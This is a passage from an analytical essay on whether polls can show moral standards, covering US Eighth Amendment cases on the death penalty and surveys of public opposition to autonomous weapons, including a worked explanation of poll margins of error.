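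The reply is partly persuasive, though sparing a prisoner still overrides the voters who wanted the penalty. It fails when a state cites public support as a reason to allow executions. Steven Barkan and Steven Cohn, in *Racial Prejudice and Support for the Death Penalty by Whites* (1994), found that white Americans' support for the death penalty was associated with antipathy toward black people and belief in racial stereotypes. This does not show that supporters in general are prejudiced, but it gives a judge a reason to ask why a majority holds its view before relying on it. Researchers could add survey questions about reasons and consistency, but someone would still have to decide which answers express prejudice, and a survey cannot make that moral judgment for a court.

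### When opinion becomes harsher

In *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997), Antonin Scalia responded to the phrase "maturing society" by arguing that people adopt a bill of rights because they doubt that societies always "'mature,' as opposed to rot." American opinion on the death penalty gives him some support. Gallup recorded 42% in favor in 1966 and 80% in 1994. A judge who followed opinion closely might have abolished the penalty in 1966 and restored it in 1994.

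California went through a similar reversal in less than a year. In February 1972 the state's supreme court held in *People v. Anderson* that the California constitution barred the death penalty. The judges considered public acceptance relevant but not controlling, and doubted that polls about a punishment so remote from respondents' lives could show what an informed public would accept. That November about two-thirds of voters approved an amendment that brought the death penalty back.

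Defenders of the evolving standards test reply that it allows change in only one direction. At oral argument in *Atkins*, one justice said the test "has to be a one-way ratchet", for the reason O'Connor had given in *Thompson v. Oklahoma*. The justice was pointing out a difficulty, but *Eighth Amendment Stare Decisis* (2025) presents this as a principle. In most areas of law, *stare decisis* means that courts should normally follow their earlier decisions. Under the Eighth Amendment, according to the article, it should mean following the evolving standards themselves, so the Court would overrule precedents that permit harsh punishments and keep those that forbid them.

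A test that can only become more lenient protects prisoners from a harsher majority. This has some justification, because nobody can correct an execution that the Court wrongly allowed, whereas a prisoner whose execution it wrongly barred usually stays in prison for life. However, such a test no longer measures current standards. It preserves the most lenient consensus that the Court has ever found, even if the finding was mistaken or the consensus has since disappeared. To justify calling the standards "evolving", a defender of the test would have to show that leniency is moral progress, which polls cannot do.

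A less rigid rule would let public opinion loosen a protection, but only on much stronger evidence than was needed to create it. Judge Divine's order and the recent child-rape laws would fall well short of that standard, since only a minority of states have acted. Californians used an even clearer method in 1972, when they changed their constitution openly instead of asking judges to find that it had changed. The US Constitution is far harder to amend, normally requiring two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a few years of harsher polls would not be enough.

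### A meaning fixed in 1791

The last objection, from originalists, is that current opinion is irrelevant because the Constitution keeps its original meaning. In *Textualism and the Eighth Amendment*, the federal appeals judge Hardiman argues that the evolving standards test has an illegitimate origin in *Trop v. Dulles* and gives judges unbounded discretion. If he is right, even a better poll could not show what the amendment prohibits.

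Justice Neil Gorsuch set out the originalist reading of the Eighth Amendment for the Supreme Court majority in *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019). Russell Bucklew, a Missouri prisoner with a condition that caused tumors, argued that lethal injection might make him feel suffocated for several minutes. Gorsuch looked to dictionaries and legal writing from around the time of the amendment and concluded that it banned punishments that added "terror, pain, or disgrace" to death and had long fallen out of use, such as disemboweling and burning alive. Because death was the standard penalty for serious crimes when the Constitution was written, and the Fifth Amendment mentions capital crimes, he inferred that judges have "no license to end a debate reserved for the people and their representatives."

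The Volokh Conspiracy calls the opinion explicitly originalist and describes this as rare, if not unprecedented, in the Court's modern treatment of the clause. *The Death of the Evolving Standards of Decency* (Ryan, 2024) explains that the conflict was likely because the Eighth Amendment is the only area in which the Court has consistently and explicitly let a constitutional rule develop with society, while a majority of the current justices are committed to originalism.

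Originalists have a strong case that the people of 1791 did not intend to abolish the death penalty, but a weaker one that they meant to approve forever of every punishment they used. Gorsuch cites an April 1790 law by which the first Congress made several crimes punishable by death. The same law allowed courts to have thieves publicly whipped with up to 39 strokes. If it proves that executions are constitutional, it should prove the same about whipping.

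Gorsuch's opinion suggests that the people can give up such punishments themselves. He points out that states moved from hanging to electrocution, gas and lethal injection in search of less painful methods, without orders from the Court. But legislatures do not always act. Arkansas prison guards were still whipping prisoners with a leather strap in the 1960s. A federal appeals court stopped them in *Jackson v. Bishop* (1968). One reason Judge Harry Blackmun gave was that "public opinion is obviously adverse." His evidence was the lawyers' concession that only two states still allowed the strap.

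The best reply to originalism is probably Dworkin's, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished a general concept, such as cruelty, from people's particular conceptions of it. The framers put the concept in the Constitution without listing the punishments they considered cruel. A judge can therefore apply the amendment differently without changing its meaning, for example by concluding that the framers were wrong about whipping. But this argument doesn't support relying on polls, since today's majority can be as wrong about cruelty as the majority of 1791 was.

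"Unusual" is different because it refers to practice, and current practice matters even in the originalist opinions. In the Supreme Court's *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), Gorsuch found that fines and short jail terms for camping on public property were not unusual, partly because many cities and states "today employ" similar punishments for similar offenses. If current use can show that a punishment is usual, then a punishment's falling out of use should be some evidence that it has become unusual. The Court has not said how far it would take this reasoning. Under such a reading, a count of laws and sentences could still be relevant, but polls would add very little.

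### *Hamm v. Smith* and the state of the test

The Supreme Court had a chance to choose between these approaches in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Clifton Smith had murdered a man in Alabama in 1997. On five IQ tests he scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74, all slightly above the usual limit of 70 for intellectual disability. Lower federal courts considered the margin of error in the scores together with evidence about his daily functioning. They found that he was intellectually disabled, so *Atkins* barred Alabama from executing him.

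Alabama asked the Supreme Court to review how courts should treat several IQ scores, but it also attacked the evolving standards test. Steiker, in *Hamm v. Smith and the future of capital punishment*, describes the test as "hanging by a thread". Nineteen states urged the Court to rethink it, and the federal government called the framework behind *Atkins* "moribund". But at an argument that lasted more than two hours, the justices asked mostly about IQ scores. Only Justice Samuel Alito mentioned evolving standards, and only once, while trying to work out how to decide the case under existing precedents.

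On May 21, 2026, the Court dismissed the case in one sentence without ruling on either issue, so the lower courts' decision in Smith's favor stands. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, treated *Atkins* as settled law and explained why the case was unsuitable for a ruling on how to assess multiple IQ scores. Alito wrote the main dissent. According to the Congressional Research Service, he criticized how the lower courts read Smith's scores and would have had them reconsider his claim under *Atkins*.

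Justice Clarence Thomas joined Alito's dissent and also wrote his own, which no other justice joined. He argued that *Atkins* "should be overruled" because the Eighth Amendment concerns methods of punishment, and executing a person with a particular IQ is not a method. Judges at the time of the founding exempted people with severe disabilities only if they could not tell good from evil. The Court had estimated in *Penry v. Lynaugh* that such people generally had an IQ of about 25 or below. Most of the people whom *Atkins* protects score much higher, so they would lose their exemption under Thomas's reading.

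Thomas also wrote in a footnote that the Court "has stopped using" the evolving standards approach. He cited six cases, including *Bucklew*, *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021) and *Grants Pass*. The majority did not use the test in any of these three, which gives his claim some support. But the Court did not need to decide in any of them whether a punishment is unacceptable for a whole class of offenders or crimes, which is the question the test is used to answer.

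*Bucklew* was about a method of execution, and *Facial and As-Applied Cruelty* (Dorf on Law, 2019) observes that the Court had also left the evolving standards language out of *Baze v. Rees*, an earlier lethal injection case. The Court decided *Baze* in 2008, the same year it applied the test in *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, so the test's absence from a case about methods does not show that the justices have given it up. The post still treats the omission in *Bucklew* as ominous, warning that the Court sometimes introduces a new approach in a case where it makes no difference and later relies on it in one where it does.

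In *Jones*, a man who had killed his grandfather at 15 challenged his sentence of life without parole. Justice Brett Kavanaugh held for the majority that a judge could impose the sentence without a separate finding that the offender was permanently incorrigible. The dispute was about procedure under *Miller v. Alabama*, which the Court had decided by applying evolving standards. Kavanaugh wrote that the decision "carefully follows" *Miller*. Sotomayor, in dissent, accused him of emptying *Miller* of much of its content, but the Court did not overrule it.

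*Grants Pass* is even further from *Atkins*, because its main issue was what a government may make a crime. As Stinneford explains in *Law, Politics, and the Eighth Amendment*, people without homes had challenged a city's ban on public camping, and a federal appeals court had ruled that the city was in effect punishing them for being homeless. Twenty states asked the Court to use the case to discard *Trop*, but the majority did not. It also declined to reconsider *Robinson v. California*, a 1962 decision against punishing people for being addicted to drugs, even though Gorsuch thought *Robinson* fitted badly with the amendment's original meaning.

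Thomas's argument from the text of *Grants Pass* is stronger than his argument from what it omits. Gorsuch wrote there that the clause is directed at the "method or kind of punishment" that follows a conviction. Thomas reads this as rejecting the idea that the amendment bans all excessive punishments, and *Atkins* depends on that idea. If a majority adopted his reading in a case about a class of offenders, the exemptions for juveniles and for people with intellectual disability would be in danger.

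The justices who favored prisoners had also begun to rely less on society's standards. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the majority rejected Texas's way of identifying intellectual disability. Chief Justice John Roberts complained in dissent that the majority had relied "solely" on what it took to be a medical consensus rather than state practice. Relying on medical consensus gives prisoners some protection from changes in public opinion, but also makes polls less relevant.

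Even supporters of Thomas's position describe the law differently. The Volokh Conspiracy's *New in Civitas*, written after *Hamm*, urges states to ask the Court to overrule *Atkins* in every suitable case, but concedes that the Eighth Amendment "still follows" evolving standards. That description seems more accurate. *Atkins* still binds every lower court, because a dismissal sets no precedent and only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. A lower court must follow a precedent that directly controls a case even if the justices have undermined its reasoning elsewhere.

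Vladeck criticizes the Court's turn toward 1791. In his newsletter of October 12, 2026, he illustrates that turn with a plan by Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to live-stream the execution by firing squad of Nidal Hasan, who carried out the 2009 Fort Hood shooting. Vladeck thinks a majority of the justices would once probably have found this inconsistent with evolving standards, but that the country's move away from public executions, and the reasons for it, would matter much less to the justices now.

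His contrast may be too sharp. The last public execution in the United States was in the 1930s, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Regrets He Had to Cancel Pete Hegseth's Plan to Livestream*. Under *Bucklew*, a lawyer could argue that public execution has long fallen out of use and that broadcasting a death adds disgrace to it. But the lawyer would have to persuade the Court that a punishment common in 1791 can become unusual later. No court had to decide, because President Trump called off the live stream on October 15 after senators of both parties and the head of the Catholic bishops' conference condemned it. An originalist could cite this as proof that politics can enforce public standards without judges. But few prisoners' cases attract the national attention that this plan did.

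State courts can also keep a similar test under their own constitutions, whatever the US Supreme Court decides. In *State v. Santiago* (2015), Connecticut's supreme court held that the death penalty no longer met the state's contemporary standards of decency. The legislature had abolished it for future crimes three years earlier but kept it for earlier ones. In *Commonwealth v. Mattis* (2024), the highest court in Massachusetts relied partly on contemporary standards of decency when it barred life without parole for offenders aged 18 to 20. Florida's constitution, by contrast, requires state judges to follow the US Supreme Court's interpretation of the Eighth Amendment, so if that Court changed its test, the change would apply in Florida too.

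### *Repouille* and *Makwanyane*

Judges have faced the same problem outside the Eighth Amendment. In *Repouille v. United States* (1947), a federal appeals court in New York applied a law requiring new citizens to have shown "good moral character" for the previous five years. Louis Repouille had used chloroform to kill his 13-year-old son, who was blind, mute and severely disabled from birth. He applied for citizenship a few weeks before five years had passed. The jury had convicted him only of second-degree manslaughter and recommended the "utmost clemency", and the trial judge had put him on probation.

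Judge Learned Hand read the statute as referring to the moral conventions generally accepted at the time, not to his own beliefs. He considered the jury's leniency but did not treat it as decisive, because a man in Massachusetts had received life imprisonment for a similar killing. He admitted that he could not verify his conclusion, but he felt "reasonably secure" that only a minority of virtuous people would think such a killing justified while such killings were left to private individuals. The court refused Repouille's application but left him free to apply again, since by then the killing was more than five years in the past.

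Judge Jerome Frank dissented. He would have preferred to ask what the country's "ethical leaders" thought, but he accepted that precedent required him to consider public opinion. He saw no reason to think his colleagues knew more about public opinion than the trial judge, who had found Repouille's character good. Frank wanted to send the case back so that both sides could put reliable information on the record, which he thought would be better than guessing even if it fell short of certainty.

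Frank was right that Hand had no good evidence, but a poll would also have been hard to use. Gallup found in 1947 that 37% of Americans would let doctors end the life of an incurable patient at the request of the patient and family. Repouille was not a doctor, and his son had not made a request. Two years later, in *Schmidt v. United States*, another citizenship case, Hand wrote that even if judges could take a poll, "it would not be enough merely to count heads", because they would also have to appraise the people who answered. Like Dworkin, he thought that some opinions should count for more than others, but he looked at people's character, whereas Dworkin looked at their reasons.

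Ely's objection has less force in a case like *Repouille*, because Congress had chosen a moral standard for a statute and could replace it if judges misread the public. A constitutional right is supposed to hold even when lawmakers and their voters would prefer otherwise, and South Africa's Constitutional Court relied on this difference in *S v Makwanyane* (1995).

Themba Makwanyane and Mavuso Mchunu faced execution for four murders. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 banned "cruel, inhuman or degrading" punishment, but its negotiators had deliberately left the Constitutional Court to decide whether the death penalty was lawful. The state's lawyers argued that cruelty depends largely on contemporary attitudes, and that South Africans did not consider death too cruel a punishment for extreme cases of murder. Arthur Chaskalson, the court's president, was willing to assume that most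 South Africans supported the penalty, but he held that this could not settle the case. If public opinion were decisive, he reasoned, the country could leave rights to Parliament and would not need a constitutional court. He wrote that the new constitution existed partly to protect people who could not protect themselves through politics, including "the worst and the weakest amongst us".

All eleven judges agreed to strike down the death penalty for murder. Chaskalson based his conclusion on the rights to life and dignity, the arbitrary way courts imposed the penalty, and the state's failure to show that it deterred murder much better than a long prison term. He allowed that public opinion might have some relevance, and Sydney Kentridge, writing separately, thought a court could not entirely ignore clear public opinion. Neither explained how much weight a court could give public opinion without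 letting it decide the case.

The judgment avoids the problems of measuring opinion, but it leaves the judges with no outside check on their moral reasoning. Neither Hand nor Chaskalson measured public opinion, but Hand tried to follow it, while Chaskalson assumed he knew what it was and declined to follow it. South Africans could still have overruled him by writing the death penalty into their permanent constitution, but the one their elected representatives adopted in 1996 included an unqualified right to life.

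## Polls and survey experiments on autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, unlike the judges in *Makwanyane*, need evidence of what the public thinks, because they want governments to follow the public conscience named in the Martens Clause. They use polls as part of their evidence of what that conscience requires.

### How Human Rights Watch uses polls

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote *Heed the Call* (2018) to persuade states to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. The report argues that the Martens Clause applies to these weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them, and that they would violate both of the clause's moral standards. In its view, they would violate the principles of humanity because a machine feels no compassion and cannot understand the value of the life it takes, and the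 dictates of public conscience because the public and many governments object to them.

Human Rights Watch defines the dictates of public conscience as shared moral guidelines that rest on a knowledge of right and wrong. Following the jurist Theodor Meron, it looks for them in the opinions of the public and of governments, and it uses polls and expert statements as evidence of what the public thinks. It treats majority opposition in several polls as a sign that the public conscience is against autonomous weapons. But it concedes that polls alone "are not sufficient measures of the public conscience", because answers can depend on the question and people may answer without considering morality. It gives more weight to experts, who have usually thought about the subject for longer. In *Atkins v. Virginia*, Justice Stevens similarly used polls to support a conclusion he based mainly on other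 evidence.

Human Rights Watch is less careful when it calls public opposition "both widespread and growing". The polls it cites put opposition at 55% in 2013 and at 56% in both 2015 and 2017. A 2018 poll found 60% in favor of a ban, but it covered only Belgium. The pollsters asked different questions of different populations, so their results cannot show that opposition grew. The organization had claimed less in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. In a passage quoted by the political science blog Duck of Minerva, it wrote that many people found the idea of such weapons shocking but that there was "no consensus".

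### The early surveys

The claim in *Losing Humanity* led the political scientist Charli Carpenter to test whether Americans felt this way. In 2013 YouGov polled 1,000 Americans for her about the "trend toward using" completely autonomous weapons. The question referred to either "robotic weapons" or "lethal robots", so that she could see whether the wording affected the answers. According to Human Rights Watch, 39% strongly opposed the trend and 16% somewhat opposed it, while 53% supported a campaign to ban the weapons.

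Human Rights Watch also points out that 73% of active-duty military personnel were opposed, but this figure deserves little weight. Fewer than one in a hundred American adults are on active duty, so a sample of 1,000 would include only a handful unless the pollster had sought them out.

Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words, which makes her survey more useful than most as evidence of conscience. She reports in Good Authority, a political science site, that three of the four most common themes among opponents were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, and few mentioned foreign civilians. When Carpenter first analyzed 500 of the answers, she called the results preliminary. She also warned that they covered only Americans, whereas the diplomats who wrote the Martens Clause probably had global opinion in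 mind.

Some of these answers would meet Dworkin's demand that people be able to give reasons. One respondent wrote that killing "should be subject to conscience" and that machines have none. Others wrote "It's sick" or "It's creepy and inhumane." Carpenter takes such reactions as a sign that the public conscience is shocked, but Dworkin would probably have dismissed several of them as mere emotion. When a reader of Duck of Minerva doubted that surveys could capture public conscience, Carpenter suggested that the clause was meant to let ordinary people's humane impulses check calculating elites. She admitted she was no historian of the period, and what is known of Martens's purpose doesn't support her suggestion, since he was trying to end a deadlock over civilians who took up arms.

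In 2015 the Open Roboethics Initiative surveyed more than 1,000 people from 54 countries, and 56% opposed developing and using lethal autonomous weapons. The sample was too small to measure opinion in most of these countries, with an average of about twenty respondents in each. Of all respondents, 34% rejected the weapons because humans should always make decisions about life and death. Fewer cited unreliability, the risk that the weapons would spread, or a lack of accountability. If public conscience means a moral objection to letting machines decide who dies, 34% may be a better estimate of it than 56%, though some people who gave other reasons may have shared that objection.

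In 2017 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 11,500 people in 25 countries, and again 56% were opposed. The pollsters first mentioned a UN review of legal, moral and strategic questions about the weapons, which may have suggested to some people that something was wrong with the weapons. Opinion varied widely between countries. In Russia 69% opposed the weapons, while 60% in India and 47% in China favored them. As in the dispute over counting Wyoming and California equally, an average that gives each country the same weight may not reflect what most people think, because India and China have more than a third of the world's people.

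The Belgian survey asked about 1,000 people whether their country should support international efforts to ban autonomous weapons. Sixty percent agreed and 23% disagreed. Pax Christi Vlaanderen, a Flemish peace organization, published the results. Its role in the survey would have mattered to Chief Justice Rehnquist in judging the poll as evidence.

These majorities are smaller than those in the *Atkins* polls. Excluding questions about a change of mind, the lowest result in Rehnquist's appendix was 56% against execution, which is about the highest result in most of the autonomous weapons surveys.

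### The dispute between Horowitz and Carpenter

In a 2016 article in *Research and Politics*, Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, examined how firm this opposition was. He ran a survey experiment in which some respondents answered a question like Carpenter's with no added information. He told others to assume that the weapons would protect American troops from attack, or that they would work better than the alternatives.

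Carpenter gives some of Horowitz's results in a reply on Duck of Minerva. Among respondents given no added information, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Respondents told about the weapons' advantages were somewhat less opposed. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on the context, as it does with nuclear weapons, and that it was too early to say that public opposition put autonomous weapons in conflict with the Martens Clause.

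Carpenter made three objections. The first was that pollsters who want to know what people think should not lead them toward an answer. The second was that every scenario favored the weapons. Horowitz did not ask anyone to imagine that the weapons might malfunction, kill civilians or make war more likely, although people in her own survey had raised these worries. Her most important objection was that he had measured "the conditions under which people will deviate from baseline moral concerns for pragmatic reasons". She compared this to asking about torture after telling people that a bomb is about to explode and that torture will stop it. More people then accept torture, but that does not disprove a moral norm against it.

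Her complaint about one-sided scenarios is convincing. Horowitz could show that good news about the weapons reduces opposition, but not how much bad news would increase it. The same problem came up with the undergraduates who read one-sided material about the death penalty. Her objection to leading people is weaker. Horowitz wanted to know what effect the information had, not how many Americans opposed the weapons, and comparing groups that received different information is the normal way to find that out. People who receive no information also make assumptions, and some may be picturing a robot from a film.

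The objection about setting morality aside depends on what counts as a moral concern. Carpenter treats protecting American troops as self-interest, but soldiers' lives matter morally too. She accepts that someone who favors the weapons because they would spare civilians is making a moral argument. Some people who changed their minds may therefore have been weighing one moral concern against another. Answers to a support-or-oppose question do not distinguish them from people who put national advantage ahead of their conscience. Carpenter's survey partly supports her view, since few of the weapons' supporters mentioned foreign civilians.

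Carpenter also argued that Horowitz's data proved her right, because 50% remained opposed even after he told them that the weapons were necessary and effective. That is higher than the 48% who opposed the weapons without any added information, yet she agrees that the information made people less averse. The two percentages probably describe different groups or treat undecided people differently, so comparing them does not show how much opinion moved.

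Rehnquist raised a similar problem in *Atkins* when he complained that most of the poll questions were categorical. A person who opposes autonomous weapons in general might accept one that saved a platoon. Carpenter can reply that a moral standard may be real even if people sometimes make exceptions to it. But the exceptions matter for the treaty Human Rights Watch wants, which would ban the weapons in every case.

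### Experiments on accuracy and civilian harm

Research on other weapons shows how much the missing scenarios could matter. Horowitz had modeled his work on a study of nuclear weapons by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. That study did measure the effect of civilian deaths, as a reader pointed out after Carpenter wrote that it had not. In one scenario, a nuclear strike on a Syrian laboratory was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. The nuclear strike was preferred by 39% of respondents, and 52% were willing to approve it. Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein later found that people's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended greatly on how many civilians would die.

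Carpenter also describes Sarah Kreps's work on drone strike polls. Many pollsters had written their questions as if the strikes were legal and effective, though both points were in dispute. Support fell when Kreps removed those assumptions, and fell further when the questions let people consider civilian casualties.

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka studied attitudes to autonomous weapons in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), an experiment with a large sample of Americans. They tested three worries: that the weapons would make mistakes, that nobody would be responsible for the harm, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. There was limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more opposed.

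This result poses problems for both sides of the earlier dispute. Accuracy is a moral as well as a practical concern, because inaccurate weapons kill the wrong people, so opposition based on inaccuracy can still come from conscience. But if people object mainly to errors, their opposition could fade as the weapons improve, and a poll taken today would be weak evidence of attitudes toward a more accurate weapon in ten years. Human Rights Watch's argument from dignity applies however accurate the weapons become, but the experiment provides only modest evidence that the public shares it.

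Some opposition to autonomous weapons probably comes from moral conviction about removing humans from decisions over life and death, while other opposition depends on expected results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites recent work by Horowitz and Maxey for this finding.

A question about medicine suggests that proof of accuracy would not satisfy everyone. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only the human. If people want a human involved even when the AI is more accurate, their wish for a human in charge of weapons may partly reflect a general distrust of AI rather than a moral view about killing.

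### American polls in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, an AI company. According to YouGov (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use the company's tools for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep them out of autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Several organizations polled the public in the same few weeks.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, published *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Fox News (2026) interviewed voters on almost the same days as Quinnipiac. Gallup had asked about autonomous weapons the year before. The table compares their results.

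| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Against | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | The US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 48% | 39% |
| ITIF, February 2026 | 1,976 adults | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 49% would research them but not deploy them | 21% |
| ARI, March 2026 | 2,200 adults | AI weapons deciding on their own to take a life in war | 57% | 29% |
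| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 1,397 adults | The military using AI to select military targets | 51% | 36% |
| Fox News, March 2026 | 1,001 registered voters | The military using autonomous weapons | Nearly two-thirds uncomfortable | Not given |

In each poll that gives both figures, more people took the critical position than the favorable one, but the size of the gap depends on the question. A person can feel uncomfortable about a weapon and still want the military to have it, so the Fox News result may overstate opposition. About half the respondents to the ITIF question chose a middle option. If they had been asked only whether they supported or opposed the weapons, some of those who wanted research would probably have chosen support.

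ARI's results show how much wording can matter within one survey. Its pollster asked whether decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment", and 75% agreed. It then asked whether an AI weapon should ever be free to kill someone in war without a person's final approval. Anyone who insists on human judgment ought to reject this, but only 57% did. At least 4% of the sample must have agreed both times. Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster says, and the second question may also have confused respondents because it was phrased as a yes-or-no question but the answer options were degrees of agreement. A campaigner could accurately quote the 75% figure, and an opponent the 57% figure, from the same survey.

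Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Americans' views in the Gallup poll also changed when the question supposed that another country was developing such weapons. This resembles the effect in Horowitz's experiment and suggests that some people object to going first. They may still think the weapons are wrong and see them as a necessary evil, but that is a different standard from the one a ban would need.

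### The Quinnipiac question under the *Atkins* criteria

Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026 does well on most of Rehnquist's criteria for survey evidence. Interviewers reached 1,397 American adults between March 19 and 23 by calling randomly generated landline and cell phone numbers. The release prints every question on AI with the full results, and the university says it pays for all of its polls itself (Quinnipiac University, 2025). A court would know far more about this survey than the justices knew about any poll in *Atkins*.

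A sample of American adults would suit an Eighth Amendment case better than an argument under the Martens Clause. The clause does not refer to the conscience of one nation, and they are a small part of any global public.

The wording is a bigger problem. "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" does not specify who decides to attack, so it also covers software that only suggests targets to an officer, which is not an autonomous weapon.

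News reports would have encouraged people to think of software that helps humans choose targets. Birnbaum, in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, notes that the poll followed reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. According to Mother Jones, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System ranks possible targets, while officials insist that humans make the final decision. The 51% who opposed using AI to select targets may have been objecting to this practice, to fully autonomous weapons, or to both, and the poll results don't show which. Anyone who cites the 51% as evidence about autonomous weapons is therefore relying on a broader question.

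The phrase "military targets" may have had the opposite effect. It implies that the AI will pick out soldiers and equipment, when one of the main fears is that it will pick out civilians. Kreps found a similar assumption in questions about drone strikes. The order of the questions could have pushed people back toward opposition, since the release lists this question after a series about lost jobs, fake videos and data centers. Measuring the net effect of these influences would require a survey experiment that varied them.

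Even if the question had been perfect, the answers would not have shown a national consensus. Democrats opposed using AI to select targets by 72% to 20%, while Republicans favored it by 56% to 27%. In *Atkins*, Stevens could cite polls in which even supporters of the death penalty opposed executing people with intellectual disabilities. Here the parties disagreed, perhaps partly because people were judging the administration using the technology. Age made almost as much difference. Among adults born in 1997 or later, 69% were opposed, compared with 32% of those born before 1946.

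### Why the margin of error is 3.3 points

Quinnipiac reports a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The usual formula for a simple random sample of 1,397 people gives 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,397), or about 2.6 points. Pollsters use 50% in the formula because it produces the largest margin.

Quinnipiac's margin of error is 3.3 points rather than 2.6 because it includes the design effect. The design effect is the variance of a survey's estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. Since the margin grows with the square root of the variance, dividing 3.3 by 2.62 and squaring the result gives a design effect of about 1.6. The poll was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of fewer than 900 people.

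Much of this loss probably comes from weighting. Quinnipiac University's *Methodology* explains that the pollsters adjust their results to match census figures for gender, age, education, race and region. Suppose that half of all adults are under 45, but only 250 of 1,000 respondents are. The pollster can correct this by counting each younger person as two people and each older person as two-thirds of one. The two age groups then have the right share of the total, but the answers of 250 people now stand for half the country, so chance has more influence on the result. A common approximation for the effect of weights is:

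design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

Here *n* is the number of respondents and *w* is each respondent's weight. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,333, so the design effect is 1,000 × 1,333/1,000², or 1.33. The 1,000 weighted interviews therefore give about as much precision as 750 interviews from a simple random sample.

With either margin, the true share of adults who opposed using AI to select targets could be slightly below half, so the poll does not quite establish that a majority opposed it. The evidence that opponents outnumbered supporters is stronger. They led by 15 points, and the margin of error for a difference between two answers, though wider, is only about 6 points in this case.

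The margins of error for the online surveys should be read with more caution. YouGov drew Carpenter's sample from a panel of internet users and matched it to the population on characteristics such as age, race and party. Her published margin of 3.6 points is reliable only if people who join such panels hold much the same views as similar people who don't.

### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

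Asking about each military use of AI separately is a good way to deal with the ambiguity in Quinnipiac's question. Jungherr and colleagues did this in January 2026, when Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

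Three of the uses did not involve killing, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. In the other three, AI identified possible targets for air strikes, suggested ways to attack during combat, or controlled a defense system that found and destroyed enemy units without human intervention. The defense system was the least popular use in all nine countries. Among the lethal uses, support was highest for identifying targets and fell as the AI took over more of the decision. The public distinguishes between software that helps people choose targets and a weapon that kills on its own, so a poll about one is poor evidence of opinion about the other.

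But the ratings for the autonomous system were higher than the earlier polls would suggest. The average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. It was above the midpoint in Spain, where 66% had opposed autonomous weapons in the 2017 Ipsos survey. Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have changed some minds since then. The wording also helped raise the ratings, since Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system that destroyed enemy units, and they expect an offensive weapon would have met more moral opposition. The averages also don't measure how many people support the system, because a country can average more than 4 while many of its people give the lowest rating.

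The survey also measured moral objections separately. Respondents said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Jungherr and colleagues then calculated how strongly these views predicted a person's ratings after controlling for other attitudes. The moral objection had almost no association with support across all six uses together, but a clear negative one for the autonomous weapon (−0.17 on a standardized scale). Believing that AI benefits society had a much stronger positive association, at 0.74.

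If these figures are right, a poll about autonomous weapons measures how people feel about AI in general more than their view of the weapons themselves. That would weaken the case for treating its result as the public conscience. But this reading needs care, because people who thought AI posed greater risks to society were more willing to accept its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that such people may fear falling behind rival states, or may regard AI as important for good and ill.

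Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make unrelated answers appear to be correlated. It would also explain why people with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were slightly more supportive of the nonlethal uses. If enough respondents answered this way, the survey overstates the influence of general enthusiasm for AI and understates the influence of moral objections. Researchers could check by rewording some statements so that people who objected to the weapons would have to disagree with them.

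### How much Americans have heard

Most people who answer these questions have heard little about how armed forces already use AI. In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran, according to Mother Jones. The magazine's figures for those who had heard a little and those who had heard nothing add up to more than 100%, so at least one must be wrong. Jonathan Guyer, a co-author of the survey, thinks people would be "pretty shocked" to learn that intelligence officers use the same tools the public uses for homework and emails.

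This is a version of the Marshall hypothesis, and so far it is only a prediction. Quinnipiac's figures by age are consistent with it. Among the youngest adults, 64% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 11% of the oldest, and the youngest were far more opposed to using it to select targets. But young Americans differ from old ones in many other ways, and people who know about AI may not know about its use in war. Opposition differed little by education, at 54% among people with a four-year college degree and 50% among those without one.

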